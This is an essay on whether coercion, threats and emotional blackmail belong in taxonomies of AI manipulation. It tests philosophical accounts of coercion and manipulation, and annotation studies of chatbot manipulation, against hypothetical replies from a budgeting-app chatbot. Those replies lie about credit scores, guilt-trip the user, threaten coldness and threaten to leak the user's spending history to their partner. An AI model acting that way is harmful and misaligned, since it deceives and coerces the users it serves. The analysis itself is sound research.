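# Whether coercion, threats and intimidation belong in taxonomies of AI manipulation

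## How do persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion differ?

Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion are four ways in which one party gets another to think or act differently. Philosophers have long argued about where the lines between them fall, mostly with doctors, advertisers, politicians and robbers in mind. Now that so many people talk to chatbots, AI researchers have to draw the same lines when they mark messages in conversations as manipulative and publish the share they find. The line between manipulation and coercion is particularly hard to draw. Philosophers typically separate manipulation from coercion, which works by force or threats, yet some lists of manipulative chatbot tactics include emotional blackmail, which is a kind of threat. Whether threats belong on such lists depends partly on what the words mean and partly on what the lists are for.

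### One cancellation, six replies

Suppose a user asks the chatbot of a budgeting app to cancel their paid plan. The company would rather keep the money, and the chatbot might reply in any of these ways:

1. It states a true cost: the app will stop importing the user's bank transactions, which is a paid feature.
2. It invents a cost: cancelling will lower the user's credit score. (It won't.)
3. It induces guilt: after all that the small team behind the app has done for the user, leaving now would let them down.
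4. It announces that it will be cold to the user from now on if they cancel.
5. It warns of a loss it does not control: an outside bank pays the app's subscribers a higher savings rate, and that bank will stop paying it.
6. It threatens to send the user's spending history to their partner unless they keep the plan.

### The terms

*Influence* is the broadest term and covers any way of getting someone to think or act differently, so all six replies are attempts at it. Political theorists often call roughly the same range of methods "power". *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) starts from Robert Dahl's definition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. This definition includes physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion.

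*Rational persuasion* is influence by giving reasons that the target can weigh, such as the true cost of something. Some AI researchers use "persuasion" alone more broadly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), for example, uses it to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation. The boundary of rational persuasion is also unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which may add no new information but still don't seem obviously manipulative. Accurate facts can also raise suspicion of manipulation if the speaker has picked which ones to show.

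*Deception* is influence by causing a false belief, as the invented cost does. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing someone from acquiring a true belief also counts as deception (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). If it does, a chatbot that deliberately doesn't mention a free plan also deceives.

*Manipulation* is the hardest of the four to define, and people usually start by distinguishing it from rational persuasion and coercion. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, compares a robber who tells Valerie "your money or your life" with a charity worker who gives her moral reasons to donate. Both want her money and neither manipulates her. Valerie can see what each of them is doing, but openness alone doesn't seem to rule out manipulation, because guilt trips and nagging usually happen in plain sight and most people call them manipulative. Proposed definitions fall roughly into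 three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing or undermining reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The third group puts manipulation closest to coercion. Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Todd finds it plausible that the cases share only a family resemblance, with no single feature common to all of them.

*Coercion* is getting someone to comply by force or by threatening to make refusal costly. Kiener, in *Coercion*, separates the physical sort, such as imprisonment, from the volitional sort, in which the victim still acts but does so to avoid harm. Only the volitional sort matters for a budgeting app. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on the subject shaped most later definitions of it. With the app put into the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion, the company coerces the user if and only if:

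- the company aims to keep the user from cancelling;
- it communicates a claim to the user;
- the claim indicates that, if the user cancels, the company will do something that makes cancelling less desirable than staying;
- the user finds the claim credible;
- the user does not cancel;
- part of the user's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Theorists disagree about whether coercion has to succeed. Most agree with Nozick that it does, so a user who cancels despite the threat has faced only an attempt. Others count the attempt as coercion. Researchers who work from chat logs will often have to take the second view in practice, since they can see the message but perhaps not what the user did next. Theorists also disagree about whether coercion must be wrongful. Some accounts count a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercion, while others exclude legitimate demands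 of that sort.

A *threat* is a statement that the speaker will bring about something bad unless the target complies. Read literally, this definition also covers a company truthfully saying that it will switch off bank imports for a user who doesn't pay. Philosophers address this by comparing the proposal with a baseline situation. A threat would leave the target worse off than the baseline, and an offer would not. Losing the imports is an ordinary term of sale, because people who don't pay for a feature normally don't get it, but having one's spending history sent to one's partner is not.

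Choosing a baseline is difficult when what normally happens differs from what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is the usual morning, but a threat if the baseline is what the slave is owed. Nozick uses the baseline the slave would prefer, and so calls it a threat. An app that already leaked everyone's spending to their partners, and proposed to stop for paying customers, would raise the same problem.

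A *warning* tells someone that something bad will follow which the speaker does not control. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a warning reports a situation that exists anyway, whereas a threat creates one. So if the outside bank has no plan to cut the savings rate, the fifth reply is another invented cost. But if the company is bluffing and never meant to contact the partner, the user has been deceived about its intentions and has still received a threat. Anderson argues that a credible bluff is likely to be a worse wrong than a false warning, because it uses the speaker's power over the target. That power depends on such things as whether the speaker could do what it describes and whether the target could easily avoid it. The app does hold the spending data, but the user may have no way to check whether it can reach the partner.

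*Intimidation* is inducing fear of the speaker to get compliance, with or without a stated threat. *Blackmail* is a threat to reveal damaging information unless the target complies, as in the sixth reply. The revelation need not be wrong in itself. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to report another person's crimes to the police unless that person joins a clinical trial. *Emotional blackmail* is a threat of interpersonal costs, such as sulking or withdrawn friendship, unless the target complies, as with the cold chatbot. It has the same form as any other threat, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes it among ten everyday tactics that could reasonably be called manipulation. People who use the word that way already count one kind of threat as manipulation.

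### Which replies people sort alike

Almost everyone would call stating the true cost rational persuasion, and the warning too, as long as it is accurate and the chatbot doesn't play up the fear. Almost everyone would call the sixth reply a threat, but that doesn't settle whether a study of manipulation should count it.

The invented cost is deception on any account, but people disagree about whether it is also manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Todd is less sure, and borrows a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man at a fork in the road sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk instead, perhaps because he gets a dollar for every car that ends up there. He deceives them, but "manipulates" seems too strong. Todd guesses that the trick is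 too crude, because it relies only on people's general habit of believing what they hear and not on any special knowledge of these drivers. By that standard, a stock lie about credit scores may be plain deception, while the same lie told to a user who has just admitted worrying about a mortgage application looks more like manipulation.

Most people would call the guilt trip manipulative. It might not be if the guilt were deserved, as when someone is about to do something seriously immoral, but cancelling a subscription is not like that. Yet a definition that requires hidden influence would not count this reply as manipulation, because the user can see what the chatbot is doing.

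The cold chatbot is the least settled of the six cases. People would ordinarily call what it says manipulation, though it has the form of a threat. It may also be too weak to count as coercion, since people tend to resist saying that a trivial threat coerced someone, even someone who gave in to it. If a budgeting app turned cold, it would probably matter very little to the user. The same words from a companion chatbot that the user talks to every night could matter much more, so an annotator who sees only the sentence may not have enough information to classify it.

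### Taxonomies, codebooks and counts

A *taxonomy* is a list of categories and the relations between them. One now in use, PUPPET, has 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a chat interface that flags these tactics for users and groups them by whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. A *codebook* is a set of written rules that annotators (people or, increasingly, AI models) use to assign categories to dialogue. For example, if a taxonomy has a category for guilt, the codebook would specify which sentences belong in it.

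*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with 15 manipulation strategies, each with a definition and an operational rule that can widen it. "Fabrication" is defined as supplying false or unverifiable facts, but its rule also includes unverified conclusions stated with certainty, so a chatbot that guessed about the credit score in a confident tone would count too. The definition of "Emotional Blackmail" covers using relationships or bad outcomes to "threaten and amplify fear", with anger and "cold violence" (a Chinese expression for the silent treatment) as examples. The cold chatbot fits this definition almost word for word. The threat to the user's privacy would probably also count as emotional blackmail, because no other category on the list fits it better.

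Fourteen trained annotators applied these rules in seven pairs. Each pair scored the same 240 dialogues independently, giving every strategy 0 to 10 points, for a possible total of 150. Annotators used the scale very differently, sometimes even within a pair, and some annotators' totals ranged from 0 to 120. Yue and colleagues therefore standardised each person's scores before comparing them with an AI judge's.

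This is why researchers report *inter-annotator agreement*, the extent to which independent annotators give the same labels, and usually correct it for chance. Suppose two annotators each tick a "threat" box at random for one reply in ten. They will agree on 82% of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), mostly because both leave the box empty. A common correction subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by the largest possible gain over chance. Annotators who agree on 91% of replies then score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

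High agreement doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place, though, because two people can identically apply a rule that leaves out something important or includes something that belongs elsewhere. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion chatbots reply when users say goodbye, which is similar to the cancellation case. The two raters agreed almost perfectly, with reliability coefficients between 0.91 and 1, and the analysis kept only the replies on which they agreed. Across five apps, 37.4% of replies contained emotional manipulation. One of the six kinds counted was "Physical or Coercive Restraint", which appeared in 13.37% of the manipulative replies. Many philosophers would question whether a category labelled "coercive" belongs under manipulation.

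Akbulut and colleagues instead counted a response as manipulative if it contained at least one of eight cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. The rate was 30.3% when they instructed the model to use such cues and 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Threats are not among the eight cues, so a response that contained a threat but none of the cues would not count as manipulative unless the AI judge read the threat as an appeal to fear.

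The same six replies from the budgeting app's chatbot produce different manipulation rates under different codebooks. If the codebook lists only deception and guilt, two of the six count as manipulative, or 33%. Adding emotional blackmail raises the count to three, or 50%, and adding threats of every kind raises it to four, or 67%.

### Where threats could go

Researchers can handle threats in a study of this kind in three ways. They can count threats as one manipulation tactic among others, so that every threat raises the manipulation rate. They can make threats a separate category alongside manipulation, under the wider heading of influence, and report a rate for each. Or they can leave threats out of the study, in which case nobody records the sixth reply. The second and third options produce the same manipulation rate, but under the third, readers would not learn that the chatbot tried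 to blackmail someone.

Whether the word "manipulation", properly understood, covers threats is a separate question from what a codebook should tell annotators to record, though the two are easily confused. Some philosophers make a similar separation. Anne Barnhill, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it really is a problem. Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against manipulation.

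The answers may well differ. Someone could think the sixth reply is not manipulation in any sense and still want every study of manipulative chatbots to record it, because most users would much prefer the guilt trip. Someone else could be sure that the cold chatbot is manipulative but leave it out of the codebook because annotators can't reliably tell it from an ordinary change of tone.

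## Why do many philosophers hold that a threat is not manipulation?

Philosophers who keep threats out of manipulation mostly rely on two arguments. The first is that a threat changes the options people choose between, while manipulation interferes with how they choose. The second is that manipulation works by staying hidden, while a threat can't work unless its target notices it. Both arguments fit the budgeting app's threat to send a user's spending history to their partner if the company means it, but they fit much less well if the company is bluffing.

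### Options and decisions

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known version of the mechanism argument. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Allen Wood similarly describes coercing people as leaving them no acceptable alternative to doing what the coercer wants.

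Someone who hands their wallet to an armed robber has made no error in reasoning. They see that keeping the wallet now probably means getting shot, and they care more about living than about the cash. The problem is the situation the robber put them in. The robber even needs the victim to reason fairly well, since someone too confused to connect the gun with the wallet might not hand it over. Todd adds the qualification that coercion works through the target's capacity to deliberate only by trying to overwhelm it with considerations the target will find irresistible.

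The app's threat works in the same way. Before the message, the user could cancel and keep their spending private. After it, they have to choose between the two. A user who decides that privacy is worth the subscription fee may be thinking clearly. The guilt trip, by contrast, leaves the consequences of cancelling unchanged and tries to make the user feel a debt they don't owe.

Harry Frankfurt, however, thought that coercion requires the victim to lose control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion, he held that a coercive threat arouses a desire to avoid the penalty that is strong enough to move the victim whether or not they think complying is reasonable. A 2026 university handout on Frankfurt gives the example of a person with a pathological terror of bees who yields to the threat of a sting while recognising that accepting the sting would be more reasonable.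 Someone who calmly hands over a wallet to avoid a beating has acted under duress, but Frankfurt would not say that the robber coerced them. If Frankfurt is right, coercion does interfere with how the victim decides, and Raz's contrast fails.

Few philosophers have followed Frankfurt this far, but a weaker worry remains, which is that threats frighten people and frightened people often reason badly. A user who panics might renew without asking whether the app has their partner's contact details. The threat has then both changed the user's options and distorted their decision. Raz's distinction would still separate these two effects, but the whole message would not fit into one category.

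### Threats, offers and warnings

Changing people's options can't be enough for coercion, because a discount also changes their options. If the app offered to halve its price for users who stay, nobody would say it coerced them. So the mechanism argument depends on a way to tell threats from other proposals.

The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is Nozick's baseline comparison, which splits a proposal into two halves and compares the half that the target likes less with what would normally happen. The app's threat splits into "if you cancel, we send your spending history to your partner" and "if you stay, we don't". The user likes the first half less, and it is worse than what would normally happen, so the proposal is a threat. The discount splits into "if you stay, you pay half" and "if you cancel, you get no discount". The user likes the second half less, but getting no discount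 is normal, so the proposal is an offer. A company could also promise half price to users who stay and exposure to users who leave. Philosophers call this a "throffer", and under this method it is a threat.

Frankfurt objected that the normal course of events is too unstable to serve as the comparison. A shopkeeper who raises prices leaves regular customers worse off than they have come to expect, but has only made them a worse offer. Frankfurt proposed asking instead what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Without the shopkeeper, the customers would not have the goods, so the higher price is not a threat. The budgeting company's proposal is a threat, because nobody would be sending the user's spending history to anyone if the company were not involved. By the same test, an app that already leaks everyone's spending and offers to stop for a fee is also making a threat,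 since there would be no leaks without the company.

Frankfurt held that withholding a benefit can sometimes be a threat, although this test, taken alone, would imply that it never is. Refusing to help can be a threat when the proposer has the other person in their power, meaning that the person can't readily get what they need elsewhere, will be seriously worse off without it, and faces an unfair price. Suppose the app holds the only copy of a self-employed user's accounts, and the day before a tax deadline the company demands ten times the usual fee to release them. Frankfurt could call that a threat even though the company only proposes to withhold a service. The drawback is that anyone classifying the message must decide what a fair price would be.

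Even a clear threat does not always coerce. A 2026 university handout on Nozick describes several cases that led him to add conditions. In one, a speaker says "one more step, and you are dead", meaning to shoot. The listener sees a rock hanging dangerously overhead, takes the words as a warning about it, and stops out of caution. The speaker did not coerce the listener, so Nozick requires that the target know about the threat. The condition about the target's reasons excludes a case of Kiener's, in which a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. Finally, defying the threat has to leave the target worse off. Someone who says "if you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" may well get silence, but the other person would have been no worse off if they had kept talking. Much the same is often true when a chatbot says it will end the conversation if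 the user keeps arguing.

Some threats contain no demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* separates "I'm going to kill you", which only announces a harm, from "if you touch that, I'll slug you", which is meant to change what the listener does. Philosophers of coercion nearly always discuss the second kind, which comes with a demand. If the app's chatbot told a user who had already cancelled that they would regret it, the message would be alarming, but the user would have nothing to comply with.

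Whether the speaker controls the outcome does not always separate a warning from a threat. An employer who can decide whether a factory closes might tell workers that it will close if they vote for a union. Nozick still counts this as a warning if the employer would rather close than run a unionised factory and says so only to inform the workers. It is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to deter the workers from voting for the union.

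The disputed case is the employer who really would close and announces it to sway the vote. In a similar example, Nozick holds that a teacher who tells a lazy student they are going to fail is not threatening them, even if the teacher hopes they will work harder. The student would fail anyway, and the teacher did not choose the failing grade to make laziness less attractive. One could reply that making an announcement for its effect already brings it close to a threat.

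Cancellation messages often raise this problem. Suppose a chatbot says that the company deletes all data thirty days after a user cancels. If the rule exists to protect former customers' privacy, Nozick could call the message a warning, even if the chatbot mentions it at a convenient moment. If managers adopted the rule to make leaving painful, the message looks like a threat. An accurate warning can be rational persuasion, so the same sentence could fall at either end of the range from persuasion to coercion, depending on why the company adopted the rule. The chat log doesn't show that reason.

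### Pressure and enforcement

Nozick and most later writers explain coercion by the pressure that a threat puts on the target's will. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that this leaves out the coercer's power, which is what makes most threats work. People hand their wallets to robbers because robbers can shoot them. Anderson therefore treats coercion as a kind of enforcement, in which the coercer creates or exploits an ability to stop, disable or harm someone and uses it directly or threatens to.

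The two approaches often agree about ordinary robberies but disagree about less typical cases. Anderson considers handcuffing a suspect a plain case of coercion, while Nozick does not count it because the suspect isn't choosing anything. Anderson also thinks the law against murder coerces people, even if everyone who obeys it would have done so without any punishment. Someone who identifies coercion with particular choices that a threat has changed would struggle to find any in that case.

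Anderson's earlier article, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and the Importance of the Coercer* (2008), compares a man holding a real gun with a child holding an obvious water pistol. Both can make a threat, intend the other person to notice it and believe that it will work, which is everything Nozick requires of a coercer. Nozick can still exclude the child, but only because the supposed victim doesn't take the child seriously. Anderson thinks the explanation shouldn't rest on the victim's reaction, because that reaction depends on what guns and gunmen can do.

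On the pressure approach, the company has coerced the user if they believed the threat and stayed because of it. The case is less clear on Anderson's approach, because exposure usually damages people's interests without stopping them from doing much. Anderson's view of blackmail depends on the secret. If exposing someone's homosexuality or ancestry would put them in danger or make it hard for them to function in society, then blackmailing them resembles the central cases of coercion. If the secret is the victim's own bad behaviour, Anderson thinks the case is usually less important, since the victim gave the blackmailer that power. The app's threat might therefore be a clear case of coercion if a user's purchases reveal that they are gay, in a place where that is dangerous, but a doubtful one if the user is hiding gambling losses. On the pressure approach, the two cases would be alike if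 the users were equally frightened.

This matters because people sometimes reason that threats aren't manipulation simply because they are coercion. But the cold chatbot's threat is probably too trivial to coerce anyone, and blackmail that the user laughs off isn't coercion either if coercion has to succeed. Denying that these threats are manipulative takes some other reason. Raz's reason, in the case of the failed blackmail, is that it would have worked by changing the user's options. But the cold chatbot also attaches a penalty to leaving, and people call it manipulative anyway. Philosophers who treat some manipulation as a form of pressure start from cases like that.

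Bluffs seem at first to be a serious problem for Anderson but not for Nozick. If coercion is the use of power, it is less obvious how someone with an imitation handgun can coerce anyone. Nozick requires only that the target find the threat credible. He even used bluffs to separate coercion from a lack of freedom. A successful bluffer coerces someone who was in fact free to refuse all along, because the bluffer could not have carried out the threat. Joel Feinberg, who generally expects coercers to take active control of their victims' options, added an alternative condition to allow for bluffing.

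Anderson replies that bluffers free-ride on threats other people have carried out. An imitation handgun works because people with real guns have shot victims who refused. If too many robbers carried imitations, people would eventually stop handing over their wallets. Sincere robbers also rely on those past shootings, since few of their victims have met them before.

This seems right to me about robbers, but it is less clear what a chatbot could draw on to make its threat believable. Budgeting apps have no familiar history of exposing customers who cancel, and Anderson notes that people may not believe a threat based on unfamiliar powers, even if they should be frightened. A user might still believe the chatbot's threat because they know about human blackmailers and companies that have misused personal data.

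### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily notice. Political theorist Alan Ware had suggested something similar in 1981, and the idea fits many standard examples, such as misdirection, gaslighting and the framing of a surgeon's statistics. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't critically examine an influence they haven't noticed. Some researchers have since used versions of it to define manipulation by AI systems.

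On this definition, a threat is almost the opposite of manipulation. It gives the user a reason to stay only if they understand what the company will do and what would prevent it. Blackmail likewise fails if the victim never reads the message. A manipulator, however, can often succeed only if the target doesn't notice what is happening.

But nagging and guilt trips are open too. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone doesn't hide the nagging or its purpose, and adolescents who press a friend to smoke usually make very clear what they want the friend to do. If these are all manipulation, a threat's openness doesn't show that it isn't manipulation too. Denying that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative would save the definition, but it would conflict with much of how people ordinarily use the word.

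A better reply is that the influence can be open as long as the intention is hidden. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Othello, for example, knows that Iago is giving him advice but thinks the advice comes from a friend. Gregory Whitfield similarly holds that manipulation requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. The app's guilt trip could fit either description if the chatbot claims to speak up for a hard-working team when its real purpose is to protect revenue.

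The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that this fully solves the problem, and the doubt seems justified. Some guilt trips conceal a motive, but the teenager's motive is obvious, and nagging doesn't depend on deniability.

Whitfield's version also has the awkward consequence that the covertness argument would exclude only open threats. Suppose the chatbot never mentions sending anything and only remarks that partners are often surprised by each other's spending. The user may understand the threat, but the company can say that the chatbot was just making conversation. If influence is manipulative because the intention behind it is deniable, this veiled threat could count as manipulation even though the blunt one doesn't.

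### When the threat is a lie

If the company really will contact the partner, its threat changes what will happen if the user cancels, and does so openly. A philosopher who accepts either argument can therefore call this coercion, or at least attempted coercion, rather than manipulation.

Now suppose the company is bluffing. It doesn't know who the partner is and would never send the data. The message has changed the user's beliefs about their options but not the options themselves, since they could cancel and nothing would happen. If Raz's "options" are the real ones, the company hasn't interfered with them, and the bluff starts to look like manipulation.

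One could instead say that coercion interferes with the options people think they have. The bluff would then be coercive again, but so would the lie about the credit score, which makes cancelling look worse than it is, and hardly anyone would call that lie coercion. I think the right distinction is that in the bluff, but not in the lie, the company presents itself as the one who will cause the harm. But this distinction comes from the definition of a threat, not from the contrast between changing options and distorting decisions.

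The bluff is also partly hidden. The user can see that the company is pressuring them and what it wants, but they don't know that the threat is empty, and it would fail if they did. Someone who follows Bělohrad could say that the company is projecting an intention to contact the partner when it has none. Someone who follows Whitfield could answer that the company's intention to stop the user cancelling is impossible to deny. So people who agree that manipulation involves a hidden intention could still disagree about whether the bluff is manipulation, depending on which intention they have in mind.

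| Message | Does it change what will happen if the user cancels? | Does it depend on a false belief? | Can the user see that the company is pressuring them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere threat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bluff | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lie about the credit score | No | Yes | Usually not |

If the bluff works, it meets Nozick's conditions for coercion and is also deceptive. An act can be both, just as a robbery can also be a trespass. But the Google DeepMind study of harmful manipulation classifies deception as a kind of manipulation. On that view the bluff is both coercion and manipulation, which the usual definition of manipulation rules out. Philosophers can either drop the claim that the two categories exclude each other or adopt a rule that a message qualifying as both counts only as coercion. Raz's contrast alone doesn't show which option is better.

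Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation typically involves elements of both coercion and deception. This is probably too narrow as a general theory, because peer pressure can work without false beliefs and misdirection can work without pressure, but it describes the bluff quite well. If the bluff is manipulative because it mixes pressure with deception, then the company's threat manipulates the user only if the company is bluffing. The user and an annotator would see the same message either way.

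## When does pressure count as manipulation rather than coercion?

Some philosophers distinguish manipulation from coercion by how much pressure the influencer applies. On this view, a threat too weak to coerce someone can still manipulate them, so emotional blackmail could be manipulation even though it has the form of a threat.

### The doctor's displeasure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave one of the earliest accounts of this kind in a 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a case between convincing a patient to take a medically necessary drug and coercing them to take it. The doctor makes clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses, which intimidates the patient. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best option, but takes it for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes,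 refusing is "awkward and difficult" for the patient but not overwhelmingly so. Faden and colleagues call such cases manipulation.

The doctor's message is very close to emotional blackmail, since the only penalty for refusing is the doctor's displeasure. It also changes the patient's options, because the patient can no longer refuse and keep the doctor's goodwill. Raz would therefore have trouble calling it manipulation. Faden and colleagues don't have this difficulty. As Cohen (2025) points out in *An Elusive Concept*, they recognise a "manipulation of options" alongside the manipulation of information and psychological manipulation.

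Joel Feinberg's "spectrum of force" puts the same idea on a longer scale, which runs from outright compulsion down through coercion and manipulation to persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and instead puts calculated pressure on whatever seems likely to move them. They consider it coercive when the incentives are so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to refuse. Marcia Baron applies the idea to threats, arguing that a manipulator may use one that, in a phrase Cohen quotes, "differs mainly just in the degree of resistibility" from a coercive threat.

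Most of these writers claim only that pressure short of coercion is one way to manipulate people, and don't deny that misdirection is another. The main consequence for a list of manipulative tactics is that "threats" can't be a single entry. The list needs a rule about strength, because only weak threats belong on it.

### A lonely user and an indifferent one

Suppose a companion chatbot tells two subscribers that if they switch from the $10-a-month plan to the free one, it will be cold to them from then on. The first talks to it every night and has hardly anyone else to talk to. The second opens it occasionally and doesn't care about its tone.

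The message puts no pressure on the indifferent user, so the company has at most tried to manipulate them and failed. Whether the company has coerced the lonely user depends on how one reads Kligman and Culver's threshold. If the test is whether this particular person could refuse, and they can't bear the chatbot turning cold, then the company has coerced them. If the test is what an average rational person would do, the company has only manipulated them, because most people would simply switch plans.

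The average person's reaction is a poor test, though. Most people would also be unmoved by a threat to reveal that they are gay, either because they aren't or because everyone already knows, but the threat can still coerce someone who has reason to fear exposure. Yet if the test is only whether the particular target could refuse, any threat becomes coercive if the target is fragile enough. A reasonable compromise is to ask what a rational person in the target's situation would do. Someone with no other company might sensibly pay $10 a month to keep their evenings pleasant, and then the message would be coercive after all.

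The threshold also depends on the size of the demand. If the chatbot threatened to be cold unless the user tapped a five-star rating, almost any rational person who was even slightly bothered would tap it. Read literally, Kligman and Culver's rule classifies this as coercion, which seems wrong for such a small matter. The rule should probably also require that the threatened harm be serious.

The same sentence could be manipulation for one user, coercion for another and a failed attempt for a third. Cohen makes a similar point about "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on how the two people understand each other, this could be a fair reminder of what is at stake, a way of applying pressure or an outright threat. Annotators who can't tell which applies could classify the message by its likely effect on a typical user.

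Messages that are mild on their own may also resemble coercion when taken together. Legal scholars usually identify coercion by a wrongful threat that pressures the target into doing something. Galoob and Sheley, in *Reconceiving Coercion-Based Criminal Defenses*, argue that some coercion doesn't fit this model neatly, and give the example of coercive control, a form of abuse in which one person pervasively regulates another's choices. A chatbot that turned cold every time a lonely user mentioned seeing a friend might come to resemble coercive control. An annotator who judged its messages one at a time would record many instances of weak manipulation and no coercion.

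### Whether more pressure means coercion

Cohen doubts that the amount of pressure separates manipulation from coercion. In one of Cohen's examples, a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. In another, a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may well be harder to refuse than the threat, yet people would normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

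This objection applies to Kligman and Culver because they write of "incentives", which include rewards. Baron, who writes of threats, could say that offers don't coerce. But in another of Cohen's examples, both influencers impose a penalty. Withdrawing encouragement from someone can hurt as much as withdrawing their welfare support, or even put more pressure on them, yet people are much more likely to call the first manipulative and the second coercive. If that is right, emotional blackmail counts as manipulation because of the kind of penalty, and the company manipulates the lonely user even if they can't refuse.

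The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion reaches a similar result by stipulation, setting aside "mere disapproval, emotional manipulation, or wheedling." This limits what the entry discusses, but it isn't an argument that disapproval can never coerce anyone.

Cohen adds that even an orderly scale of pressure would leave open where to draw the line. It could go where the target can no longer resist, or where the influencer becomes mainly responsible for the decision, and these points may differ. The lonely user might have been able to switch plans with some effort, but one could still hold the company mostly responsible for their staying if it had trained the chatbot to find out who was lonely and use what it learned.

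In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to imagine someone trying to talk them into something they were reluctant to do. Participants rated 40 techniques on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion), and also rated how much choice each technique would leave them. The 40 did not include emotional blackmail, but they did include several similar techniques.

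| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Lack of choice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting evidence | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| Eliciting guilt | 4.49 | 3.69 |
| Peer pressure | 4.87 | 3.61 |
| Eliciting or expressing anger | 4.93 | 2.88 |
| Stating contractual terms | 5.04 | 4.64 |
| Intimidation | 6.35 | 4.12 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 4.31 |

The first column of ratings looks like Feinberg's spectrum, but this is weak support for it because participants had to use a scale that already put manipulation halfway to coercion. The second column fits the pressure view less well. Participants rated anger as much closer to coercion than evidence was, although they thought anger would leave them more choice. They also rated threats as more coercive than contractual terms, even though they thought the terms would leave them less choice. So resistibility doesn't seem to have been their main criterion. Their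 ratings of harm matched the order in the first column more closely, with threats at the top. However, people may misjudge what they could resist, and these participants thought that even threats would not work very well on them.

Muir and colleagues then looked for groups of techniques with similar ratings and found that two groups fitted the data best. One was persuasion. The other, which they named "manipulative-coercion", contained guilt and peer pressure as well as intimidation and threats. Ten techniques, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, didn't clearly belong to either group. The participants distinguished persuasion from manipulation and coercion more clearly than they distinguished manipulation from coercion, at least when they rated techniques without context.

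### Joining trickery and pressure

Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition of manipulation covers both misdirection and emotional blackmail, but it joins them with an "or" rather than a common feature. Rudinow first proposed that people attempt to manipulate someone when they try to influence the person's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. Rudinow then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. The final definition therefore requires either deception or playing on such a weakness.

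This nearly reverses the threshold view. Kligman and Culver count pressure that people can't be expected to resist as coercion, whereas Rudinow thinks an inability to resist is part of what makes pressure manipulative. The two views are compatible if a "weakness" is something peculiar to the target. A threat is then coercion if any rational person would give in to it, and manipulation if it works only because of the target's weakness. But loneliness isn't obviously a weakness in this sense. It could equally be a circumstance, like poverty, that makes it rational for the user to give in.

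Rudinow defines the attempt to manipulate, so his definition depends on the weakness the manipulator believes the target has. A company that wrongly thought the indifferent user was lonely would still have tried to manipulate them. It is less clear whether the company would have attempted manipulation if it had sent the same message to every subscriber without assuming anything about them. An annotator applying Rudinow's definition would look for signs that the chatbot had picked out a vulnerability, such as a reminder that the user has nobody else.

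Rudinow's best-known example also contains something very like a threat. A man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the clinic will have to admit him. He does so, the police bring him back, and the clinic admits him. Rudinow thinks Smith unquestionably manipulated both the police and the officer. Noggle points out that Smith manipulated the police by changing what they believed, but the officer by leaving him no viable alternative. The officer knew what Smith was planning, because Smith had told him.

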